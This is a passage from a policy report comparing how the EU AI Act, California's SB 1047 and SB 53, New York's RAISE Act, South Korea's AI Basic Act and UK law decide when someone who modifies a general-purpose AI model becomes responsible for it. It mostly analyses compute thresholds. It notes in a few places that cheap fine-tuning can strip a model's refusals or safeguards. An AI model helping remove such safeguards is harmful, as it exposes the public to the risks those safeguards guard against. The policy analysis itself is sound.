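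Finally, the modification has to bring about a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The idea comes from the EU's handbook on product law, the Blue Guide, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. To make the test easier to apply, the Commission uses compute as an indicator:

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

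The Commission expects a change of this size to significantly alter the model. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. For systemic-risk models, it thinks the original provider could not have foreseen how the change would affect risk.

Some developers don't publish their models' training compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

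The substitute thresholds are nearly always stricter than the normal rule, because most models in each class took more compute to train than the figure used to calculate the substitute. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so its normal threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, 63 times the substitute. A modifier therefore has good reason to estimate the original compute, which takes one multiplication if the developer has published the numbers of parameters and training tokens.

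It is unclear how strictly the one-third compute threshold applies. Under the guidelines, the legal test is whether the model has changed significantly, and the one-third figure is only an "indicative criterion", so the Commission could treat someone below the threshold as a provider if the modification had clearly made the model more dangerous. But in its questions and answers about the guidelines, the Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A small company would reasonably conclude from this that it won't count as a provider if it stays below the threshold.

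The Commission shares Hacker and Holweg's broad reading of the Act, but the rule would not cover their main example, the hate-speech chatbot, unless the Commission looked beyond compute. Fine-tuning a model on forum posts takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original.

### A worked example

Take a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, and suppose that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold for a modifier is

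(3.8 × 10^25) / 3 ≈ 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP

Now suppose that a company fine-tunes all of the weights on 100 million tokens. The Commission accepts the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^8) ≈ 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 50,000 times less than the threshold.

The guidelines also allow modifiers to calculate compute from their hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. In one example, the Commission assumes Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. On these assumptions, the fine-tuning takes about 140 chip-hours. Reaching the threshold would take 7.1 million chip-hours, or nearly ten months on 1,000 chips.

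If the modifier trains all the weights and keeps the model the same size, the number of parameters cancels out:

(6 × parameters × new tokens) / (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens / original tokens

In that case, a modifier reaches the one-third threshold by training the model on a third as many tokens as the original training used. The 405-billion-parameter model would have been trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need about 5.2 trillion more.

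The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the size of the model wouldn't matter. Training on a given dataset takes more compute with a large model than with a small one, so a fixed threshold would be easier to cross with a large model. A relative threshold avoids this but makes the result depend on how much data the original developer used. One anonymous model in the guidelines' annex has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a modifier can train it on another 12 trillion before crossing the threshold. Another has 2.5 billion parameters but was trained on only 12 trillion tokens, so the limit is 4 trillion.

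### What counts as compute

Compute is harder to count when a model generates text that is never used for training, as in reinforcement learning or the creation of artificial training data. For systemic-risk models, the Commission wants developers to include the compute used to generate this text if the data isn't public. In its example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100.

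If the same model generates and learns from the samples, each generated token takes about 2 operations per parameter and each training token about 6. When 10 of every 100 samples are used for training and all are the same length, the full count is proportional to 2 × 100 + 6 × 10 = 260, compared with 60 for training alone. Counting the generation of all the samples, including the unused ones, therefore makes the total more than four times as large. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights, so whether the same procedure creates a new model could depend on the model it started from.

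With distillation, the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count. A company can therefore give a small model much of the larger one's ability while reporting only the compute used to train the small one.

Merging is the most awkward case. The compute used to train both original models counts towards the new model's cumulative total, but the guidelines don't explain whether someone who merges two downloaded models must count the second model's training as part of the modification. If so, a hobbyist could cross the threshold for a new model in minutes by merging two models of similar size. Otherwise, merging will hardly ever meet the threshold, however much it changes the model. Because merged models are so common on sharing sites, the Commission should clarify which reading is correct.

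Compute estimates also have a permitted error margin of 30%. A modifier whose best estimate is 30% of the original compute might really have used 39%. Two honest companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same training run if it is close to the threshold.

### Who comes close to the threshold?

In July 2025 the Commission thought few modifications met the criterion. It called the rule "primarily forward-looking" because modifiers may use more compute in future. Even the reasoning training that Epoch AI studied would probably have stayed below the threshold.

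Companies are most likely to cross the threshold when modifying small models. For the 2.5-billion-parameter model in the annex, a third of the original compute is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 34,000 chip-hours on the same assumptions as before. That is 100 chips running for two weeks. A start-up that wanted the model to work well in another language could afford this, though it might have trouble finding 4 trillion tokens of suitable text. Only companies that could train a large model of their own could reach the threshold with the largest models.

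The rule therefore affects modifiers of small models first, although these models are generally less dangerous. It also makes close cases hard to find, because a modifier below the threshold isn't a provider and so has no duty under these rules to record or publish the compute it used.

### When developers update their own models

The one-third rule doesn't apply to a model's original provider. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and it remains the same model whatever that provider does to it afterwards. This holds before and after release, and whether the provider does the work itself or pays someone else to do it.

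If a developer continues to train its own model with 40% of the original compute, it legally still has the same model, but an independent company that does the same training becomes the provider of a new one. The developer already has all the duties of a provider, so this difference is less unfair than it looks. It has to keep its documentation up to date, apply its copyright policy to the new data and, for a systemic-risk model, keep assessing the risks for as long as the model exists. The independent company had no such duties until its training passed the compute threshold.

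A practical drawback of this arrangement for regulators is that a provider can improve a model a great deal without the law ever treating it as new. Because the model's legal status stays the same, how much the provider must report depends on the rules for updates. The Commission also concedes that distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it defines "model" broadly.

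### What the Commission changed after its first draft

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) originally proposed much stricter rules. The Commission published this draft in April 2025 and gave companies and others a month to comment. The table compares it with the final version.

| | Draft, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
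| A model normally counts as general-purpose above | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| A modifier becomes a provider above | About 3 × 10^21 FLOP, for any model | A third of the original compute |
| A modifier becomes a provider of a systemic-risk model | Above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP on a systemic-risk model, or if original and added compute together pass 10^25 | Above a third of the original compute of a systemic-risk model |
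| The developer's own later training creates a new model | Above the same fixed amounts | Never |

For most models, replacing the fixed threshold with a relative one greatly increased the amount of training a modifier can do before becoming a provider. With the 70-billion-parameter model, a modifier would have become a provider under the draft after training on about 8 billion tokens. Under the final guidelines it takes 5 trillion, some 630 times as many. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, also highlights the new exemption for original developers. The Commission presents the high threshold as support for innovation, since most companies can now build on existing models without becoming providers.

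The final version also lacks the draft's test for combined compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and another company adds 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. Under the draft, the second company would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model. Under the final guidelines, it normally isn't a provider at all, because it added only 22% to the original compute. The original developer's model never reached the threshold, so nobody has to assess the systemic risks of the modified model.

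This gap exists for original models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Below that range, a modifier who takes the total past 10^25 must have added more than a third of the original compute and is a provider anyway. Hacker and Holweg had praised the draft's combined test because it stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk rules by dividing development between them. The Commission could still intervene by arguing that the modification had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, but without its usual indicator.

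A sentence in the draft, left out of the final guidelines, assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. This helps to explain why the Commission felt able to set such a high threshold. The assumption was bold, because cheap fine-tuning could already remove a model's refusals. However, the Act uses "systemic risk" to mean something with a significant impact on the whole EU market, and no experiment had shown that a modification caused harm on that scale.

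### What a new provider has to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build systems on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A provider that has modified an existing model must document only its changes, and its copyright policy and summary need to cover only the new data.

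A modifier has even fewer duties if it releases the model free of charge under an open-source licence, with the weights and basic information about the model. If the model poses no systemic risk, the modifier is exempt from the documentation duties and does not need a representative. A start-up that crossed the threshold with a small open-weight model would therefore need only a copyright policy and a summary of its new training data. Neither duty would require it to test whether the model's safeguards still work.

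The modifier has much heavier duties if the original was a systemic-risk model. The Commission then presumes that the modified model is one too, even if it is open-source. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

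It is less clear whether these duties concern the whole model or only the change. The draft guidelines required the modifier to reassess the risks of the whole modified model. The final guidelines simply require the modifier to comply with the systemic-risk rules, while the Commission's questions and answers describe a modifier's duties as limited to documenting the modification. That limit works for a list of new data sources but not for a risk assessment, because the danger may come from combining old abilities with new training.

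The maximum fine for a provider that breaks the rules is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For most modifiers, the maximum would be €15 million.

### How firm is the rule?

The guidelines explain how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they don't bind companies or courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. If a modifier challenged a fine, the Court could decide that the Act doesn't cover modifiers of general-purpose models at all. It could also accept that it does but reject the one-third figure, perhaps because a much smaller change can also be significant. Hacker and Holweg advise organisations that fine-tune a model significantly to assume, as a precaution, that they have become providers.

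The 2026 amendments to the Act appear to leave the matter unsettled. Recitals 1 to 44 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explain changes on subjects from staff training to machinery, but do not mention when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. An independent website's summary of the same name gives an incomplete list of eleven changes in force since 27 July 2026 or due later, none of them to Article 25 or the articles on general-purpose models.

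The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

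## Where have lawmakers outside the EU drawn the line?

California, New York and South Korea also use training compute to identify the models that need the most attention. All three set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. They differ in how they treat someone who starts from another developer's model, and the differences are clearest when each law is applied to the same few cases.

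### California's first attempt

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, dealt with modification in more detail than the state laws that followed it. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol before training and keep the ability to shut their models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

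The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A model was covered if it was trained from scratch using more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or if it was made by fine-tuning an existing covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model above those thresholds had all the duties of a developer.

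An earlier version of the bill set the line for modifiers at a quarter of the original model's compute. The two thresholds are equal for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but the fixed figure is stricter for larger models. For a model that took 10^27 operations, a quarter is 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the fixed figure. The fixed figure is also easier to apply, because a modifier only has to know that the original is a covered model, not exactly how much compute went into it.

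The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analysed a version of the bill in June that had only the compute figure, and lawmakers added the $10 million condition later. On the European Commission's assumptions about chips, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 17 million chip-hours, which would cost less than $10 million only if a chip-hour cost less than about 60 cents. The price in 2024 was several times that, so the condition changed little at the time, but it would have protected modifiers if computing had become much cheaper.

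### Leaving small modifications with the original developer

SB 1047 classed modified models below the line as "covered model derivatives". The term included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies changed in ways other than fine-tuning, and some fine-tuned copies. Under the bill, the original developer could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm.

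The final wording has a strange gap. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this means a copy fine-tuned for $200 was neither a covered model nor a derivative, and the same is true of nearly all fine-tuned copies in practice. The June version had no such gap because it counted every copy fine-tuned below the compute line. The legislature probably added the $10 million threshold to this definition by mistake when adding it elsewhere.

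The bill would still have required original developers to describe in their safety protocols how they tested for the risks of "post-training modifications". It defined these to include fine-tuning, access to tools and the removal of safeguards, and set no minimum cost, so cheap fine-tuning would have counted.

Developers of open-weight models, including Meta, objected that this made them responsible for the acts of strangers they could neither see nor stop. Under such a rule, a developer's lawyers might advise against publishing the weights, and start-ups and universities that build on open models would then lose access to them.

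The bill's supporters replied that the duties were narrower than this. Full shutdown applied only to copies that the developer controlled, and the committee told the open-source community in its analysis that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". The June version had required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models and derivatives were safe, and the final version required "reasonable care". Critical harm did not include harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Anyone who modified a model using more compute than the bill's threshold became a developer themselves.

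This deals with the kill switch but only partly with liability. A developer would still have had to guess how much care a court would later consider reasonable, with little agreement on how to test a model for malicious fine-tuning. But only the original developer can run such a test before the weights are public. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss a year later without any law requiring it, which suggests that at least a large company could have complied.

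Newsom accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed, he objected that SB 1047 did not rest on an empirical study of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He set up an expert group, and Wiener based a lighter bill on its report.

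### How SB 53 counts compute

Newsom signed that bill in September 2025. It mainly requires developers to be open about safety, including by publishing a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. It has no separate category for derivative models.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". SB 1047 had left it unclear whether to add later training to the original run. SB 53 settles this, and the answer seems at first to catch a great many people. Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a start-up fine-tunes it with another 10^21. The total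 is

2 × 10^26 + 10^21 = 2.00001 × 10^26

so the start-up's version is a frontier model.

But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", a term defined more narrowly as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The start-up used 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold, so it is not a frontier developer even though it has made a frontier model.

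A lawyer could argue the opposite, that anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model may be a frontier developer, because the definition of that term refers back to the threshold, which includes the original run. This reading gives little meaning to the words about what the person has used, and it conflicts with the legislature's stated wish to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". On the better reading, a modifier must itself use more than 10^26 operations, which would take nearly eight months on 10,000 of the chips in the Commission's examples.

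The answer may differ for a company that already counts as a frontier developer because of another model. Its duty to publish a report covers "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", and the statute does not require the company to have trained the original. A large developer that adapts a rival's open-weight model might therefore have to report on it, while a start-up that makes the same change does not.

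It is unclear whether anyone has to assess the start-up's version, which the original developer did not release. However, SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" to include risk from a developer's own deployment of a model, and "deploy" includes making the model available for others to modify. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing such risks. It arguably has to consider what others could do by modifying the weights it releases, but the statute does not require it to test for that, as SB 1047 would have.

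SB 53 also has the gap that opened in the EU when the Commission dropped its test for combined compute. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the total exceeds the threshold, but neither company used enough compute to be a frontier developer. The first company would be one if it did all the training itself. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the same definition in New York's law, points out that later training can take a model over the threshold even if pre-training did not. In practice, this matters for developers who keep training their own models.

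### New York drops its rule on distillation

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the computing cost more than $5 million. No other law discussed here has dealt with distillation so directly. The original definition was broad enough to include any supervised training of a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the two ended up with similar abilities.

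The distillation rule would have applied to fewer companies than it seems to. Only a "large developer" had duties, meaning a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing. A start-up that spent only $6 million distilling a frontier model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The rule would mainly have stopped the largest companies from treating their smaller, distilled models as exempt.

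Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repealed and replaced the original article, removing the cost threshold and the distillation rule. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) now defines frontier models and frontier developers in almost the same words as SB 53, and uses the same $500 million revenue figure for large developers. Someone who lightly modifies a very large open-weight model is therefore in the same position in New York as in California.

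For two sizes of original model, the table compares how much compute an independent modifier must use before these rules treat it as a developer or provider.

| Original training compute | SB 1047, earlier version | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 and RAISE | EU one-third rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^25 |
| 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 |

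The two state laws are more lenient than EU law for the smaller model and stricter for the larger one. The thresholds in all of these laws are thousands of times what ordinary fine-tuning takes.

### South Korea looks at more than compute

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires companies to manage risks throughout the life of the most powerful AI systems and to monitor safety incidents. It applies only to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute, use the most advanced technology, and pose a risk of widespread and significant impact on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The compute threshold comes from the presidential decree that implements the act, and a system above it is still exempt if it fails either of the other conditions. In *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, Asia News Network expected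 the rules to cover only a very limited set of advanced models.

In South Korea, the duties normally fall on the developer that trained the AI, but a company that substantially modifies it can become responsible too. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* reports that the science ministry's non-binding guidelines give several examples of such modifications, including fine-tuning that changes the AI's scope or risk profile, changes to its architecture, and changes to where it runs that expand its use. None of these depends on compute. A start-up that cheaply fine-tunes a very large open-weight model to stop refusing requests has changed the model's risk profile, so the start-up could be responsible in South Korea even though it has no duties under SB 53.

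Another example in the guidelines is retraining a third or more of the model's parameters (Eichen's article has "retaining", presumably a misprint). This resembles the EU's one-third rule but counts parameters rather than compute. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters, so even an hour-long run using a tiny fraction of the original compute would qualify. LoRA keeps the original parameters frozen, so someone could argue that it retrains none of them and that modifiers could avoid the criterion by using it.

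In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a binding notice to implement Article 32. Most of what is known about the draft comes from its critics, including BSA, a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) describes a rule that would close the gap in SB 53. A company whose substantial modification brings an AI within Article 32 would take on all of the article's duties. All computation related to training, including fine-tuning and data preparation, would count towards the 10^26 threshold unless it made no "substantial contribution" to the AI's capabilities. In the earlier example, the company that adds 2 × 10^25 to another's 9 × 10^25 could become responsible for the whole model.

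BSA complains that the draft does not define "substantial modification" or "substantial contribution" and puts the burden on the wrong party. The modifier would have to assess risks from the original training without access to the training data or test results, while the original developer would have no duties under Article 32 because its model was below the threshold. BSA wants to limit the modifier's duties to the risks of its own modification, much as recital 109 does in the EU.

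BSA's complaint about access is fair, but BSA also asks that the original developer not be automatically responsible for risks that arise from later modifications. If a danger comes from combining an ability in the original model with a small amount of new training, the developer and the modifier could then each plausibly leave it to the other. Requiring the original developer to share its test results with the modifier would address BSA's concern more directly than BSA's own proposal.

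The Korean rules may change soon. Members of parliament proposed nine amendments to the act between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate models as high-risk if they seriously threatened national security or public safety, which would make a fixed threshold less important. In November the national AI strategy committee decided to amend the act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The ministry has promised not to impose fines during the first year, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

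### A line drawn by purpose

The UK government took a different approach to one kind of harm. Its Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for creating images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence applies regardless of the amount of training, so it covers a person who trains a small add-on for an image generator on a home computer for this purpose. It does not cover a company that trains an enormous general-purpose model.

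For this kind of material, purpose is a much better test than compute, because modified image generators fall far below every compute threshold. The offence also covers people who possess or pass on the tool, so prosecutors don't have to prove who trained it.

The approach works because the purpose is never legitimate. A biology model is harder to classify because the same fine-tuning could help a vaccine laboratory or someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous. The model files might be identical in both cases. A purpose test also doesn't cover accidents, such as when fine-tuning for a harmless purpose weakens a model's safeguards.

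Purpose also matters in South Korea, though less. Eichen reports that a company that builds a general-purpose model into a "high-impact" system, such as one that makes loan decisions, counts as a developer of that system even if it doesn't change the model's weights.

### Has the federal government displaced the state laws?

The US federal government has regulated model weights through export controls. A January 2025 Biden administration rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. In June 2026, it used export controls to restrict a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Neither measure replaced the state laws on safety.

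The more serious threat to those laws is an executive order that President Trump issued in December 2025 to limit state regulation of AI. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions it as part of the dispute over whether the states or the federal government should govern AI. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, federal agencies could argue in court that New York is forcing companies to speak, contrary to the First Amendment, or that differing state rules burden trade between states. The administration also wants Congress to pass a single federal law, and Pozza, Scott and White see the RAISE Act as in tension with that aim.

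An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge a state law, but repealing one takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In mid-November 2026 the New York law was still on course to take effect, and the state had recently started registering the companies the law covers, according to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026). The amended act also lets New York's regulator allow developers to report incidents under a federal standard instead, if that standard is at least as strict.

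| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Who is covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million | The modifier; below the line, the original developer had to plan for modifications | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Developers that used this much compute themselves, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
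| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP in total, the most advanced technology and a risk of widespread impact | The original developer, and companies that substantially modify the AI | In force since 22 January 2026, with no fines in the first year; binding notice in draft in August 2026 |
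| United Kingdom, Crime and Policing Bill | Making or adapting a tool to create child sexual abuse images | Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies it | Introduced in February 2025 |
| United States, export rule on weights | Closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Exporters of the weights | Issued in January 2025; rescission announced in May 2025 |

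## Is compute the right measure, and what could replace it?

Most of the laws described so far use compute to decide which modifiers have duties. Williams and colleagues argue that such a threshold should be a good proxy for risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many people. For modifications, compute is fairly easy to measure and covers very few people, but it is a poor guide to risk. Researchers have proposed several replacements. Some track risk better than compute, but all of them take more work or judgement to apply.

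### The case for compute

The best arguments for using compute as the measure concern original models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold puts the duties on companies that can afford them.

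Compute also roughly tracks ability. Among 231 language models that Epoch AI compared, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next word. This makes a compute threshold hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below it usually ends up with a weaker model. By contrast, a developer could get under a threshold based on test scores by training the model to do badly on the test. A paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, concludes that compute is currently the most suitable metric for finding models that deserve "further scrutiny".

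These arguments are weaker for modifications. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates only weakly with average performance across many tests and doesn't reliably predict performance on any one of them. Someone modifying a model usually cares about one kind of task. Once a model has had enough pre-training, the choice of technique may also matter more than the amount of compute.

Compute can also be hard to measure. Williams and colleagues note that modifiers may not always be able to work out how much compute they used, and suggest counting training data instead. Even developers with good records can get different answers depending on the method they use. Erben and colleagues compared chip-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference hardly matters for a threshold meant to separate models by factors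 of ten, but it could decide a case close to the one-third threshold.

### Where compute fails

The most serious problem with compute as a measure is that a modification using very little of it can greatly change a model's risk, as it did in the experiments on refusals and insecure code. Small amounts of training can also add ability. Erben and colleagues cite Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from Meta's largest Llama model. One stage of its training, which taught the model to prefer better answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 used to train the Llama model. That stage raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. This overall gain was small, but Erben and colleagues warn that such techniques can greatly improve particular abilities, including some that matter for systemic risk.

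Training on another model's output, as in distillation, can also add ability with little compute. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, a model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained on high-quality synthetic data. Its score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68%, for about 2% more compute. Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to produce reusable synthetic data, partly because it is hard to tell from a dataset which model generated it. This is practical but hard to reconcile with recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Hacker and Holweg suggest presuming that a model distilled from one above a compute threshold has inherited its abilities, unless there is evidence otherwise. That would work only where the regulator knows which model the new one was distilled from.

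In reinforcement learning, counting the compute a model uses to generate its training data can raise the total far more than in the Commission's example of 100 samples. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. Counting both makes the total more than 500 times as large as counting the learning alone. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to generate the moves, because the moves were useful mainly to that model at that point in its training.

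It is also uncertain whether the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models would cross the one-third threshold if an independent company did it, because few developers publish the figures that would settle this. The threshold is a third of the original compute, which equals 25% of the final total. Erben and colleagues put later training at about 20% of the total for DeepSeek's R1, which is just under the threshold. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate of 40% for OpenAI's o1, which would be well over it. Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning training was below 20%.

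Several modifications can also add up without any one reaching the threshold. Suppose three unrelated companies modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original training compute. The final version has had 1.9 times as much training compute as the original (1 + 3 × 0.3), but none of the companies has crossed the one-third threshold. A regulator could add the stages together if one company did them all, but it is less obvious that the third company should answer for what the other two did.

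Combining models creates a similar loophole. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one model that uses different parts for different inputs. Its training compute could be counted as the sum, 10^26 FLOP, or as the largest contribution, 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the largest, because joining models doesn't add up their abilities. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, though they know of no evidence that anyone does. They expect any definition of compute to encourage designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

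CERRE (2025), in a paper on technological neutrality, objects to relying on any threshold based on a single measure. The AI Act's original rules covered systems according to their purpose, whatever technology they used. Lawmakers added the compute thresholds after ChatGPT appeared. A threshold based on training compute favours techniques that improve a model in other ways, for example by giving it tools or more time to reason about each question.

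Williams and colleagues also consider other simple measures, each with its own weaknesses.

| Possible measure | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The modifier's revenue or number of staff | Easy to check | A poor guide to risk |
| Cost of the modification | Easy to check | Misses cheap removal of safeguards, and a modifier can stop just below the threshold |
| Amount of training data | Easy to check | Misses small harmful datasets and changes that involve no training |
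| Type of training data, such as material on biological weapons | Aims directly at some of the worst risks | Hard to separate from ordinary biology |
| Improvement in the model's capabilities | A good proxy for some risks | Requires testing, and the result comes only after the modification |

### Thresholds that go out of date

As developers find more efficient methods, they need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so a threshold meant to catch models at that level should fall over time. But regulators also have reasons to raise it, because people may learn to defend against abilities that were once dangerous, and regulators have the staff to examine only so many models.

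Erben and colleagues think the reasons for raising the threshold are stronger. They recommend moving the EU's systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They think a compute threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They suggest reviewing it twice a year or tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute.

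Raising the threshold once wouldn't help for long. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 17 to 20 months.

The question became more pressing in 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. The threshold dates from 2023, and experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold as technology develops, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If thirty models qualified, the unit would have little more than one person per model.

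Hacker and Holweg make a good argument against a threshold that moves with the largest models. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by comparison with the most advanced models. If regulators kept updating that comparison, a model such as GPT-4 would leave the stricter class when a better one appeared, even though it was no safer than before. It might even become riskier, because developers tend to pay less attention to old models. Hacker and Holweg therefore prefer a fairly fixed standard.

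This matters for modification because people can keep modifying an open-weight model long after its developer has stopped working on it. Under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model, at about 3.8 × 10^25, would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, so the heavier duties would not normally apply to a company that modified it extensively. The Act would still let the Commission classify individual models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A higher threshold makes sense for deciding which new models a small team should examine first, but the case for using it to release older models from the rules is weaker.

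The one-third rule also becomes outdated, though more slowly. It adjusts to the size of each model but not to better training methods. If modifiers learn to get more out of the same compute, the rule will let them make increasingly large changes without becoming providers.

### Comparing abilities before and after

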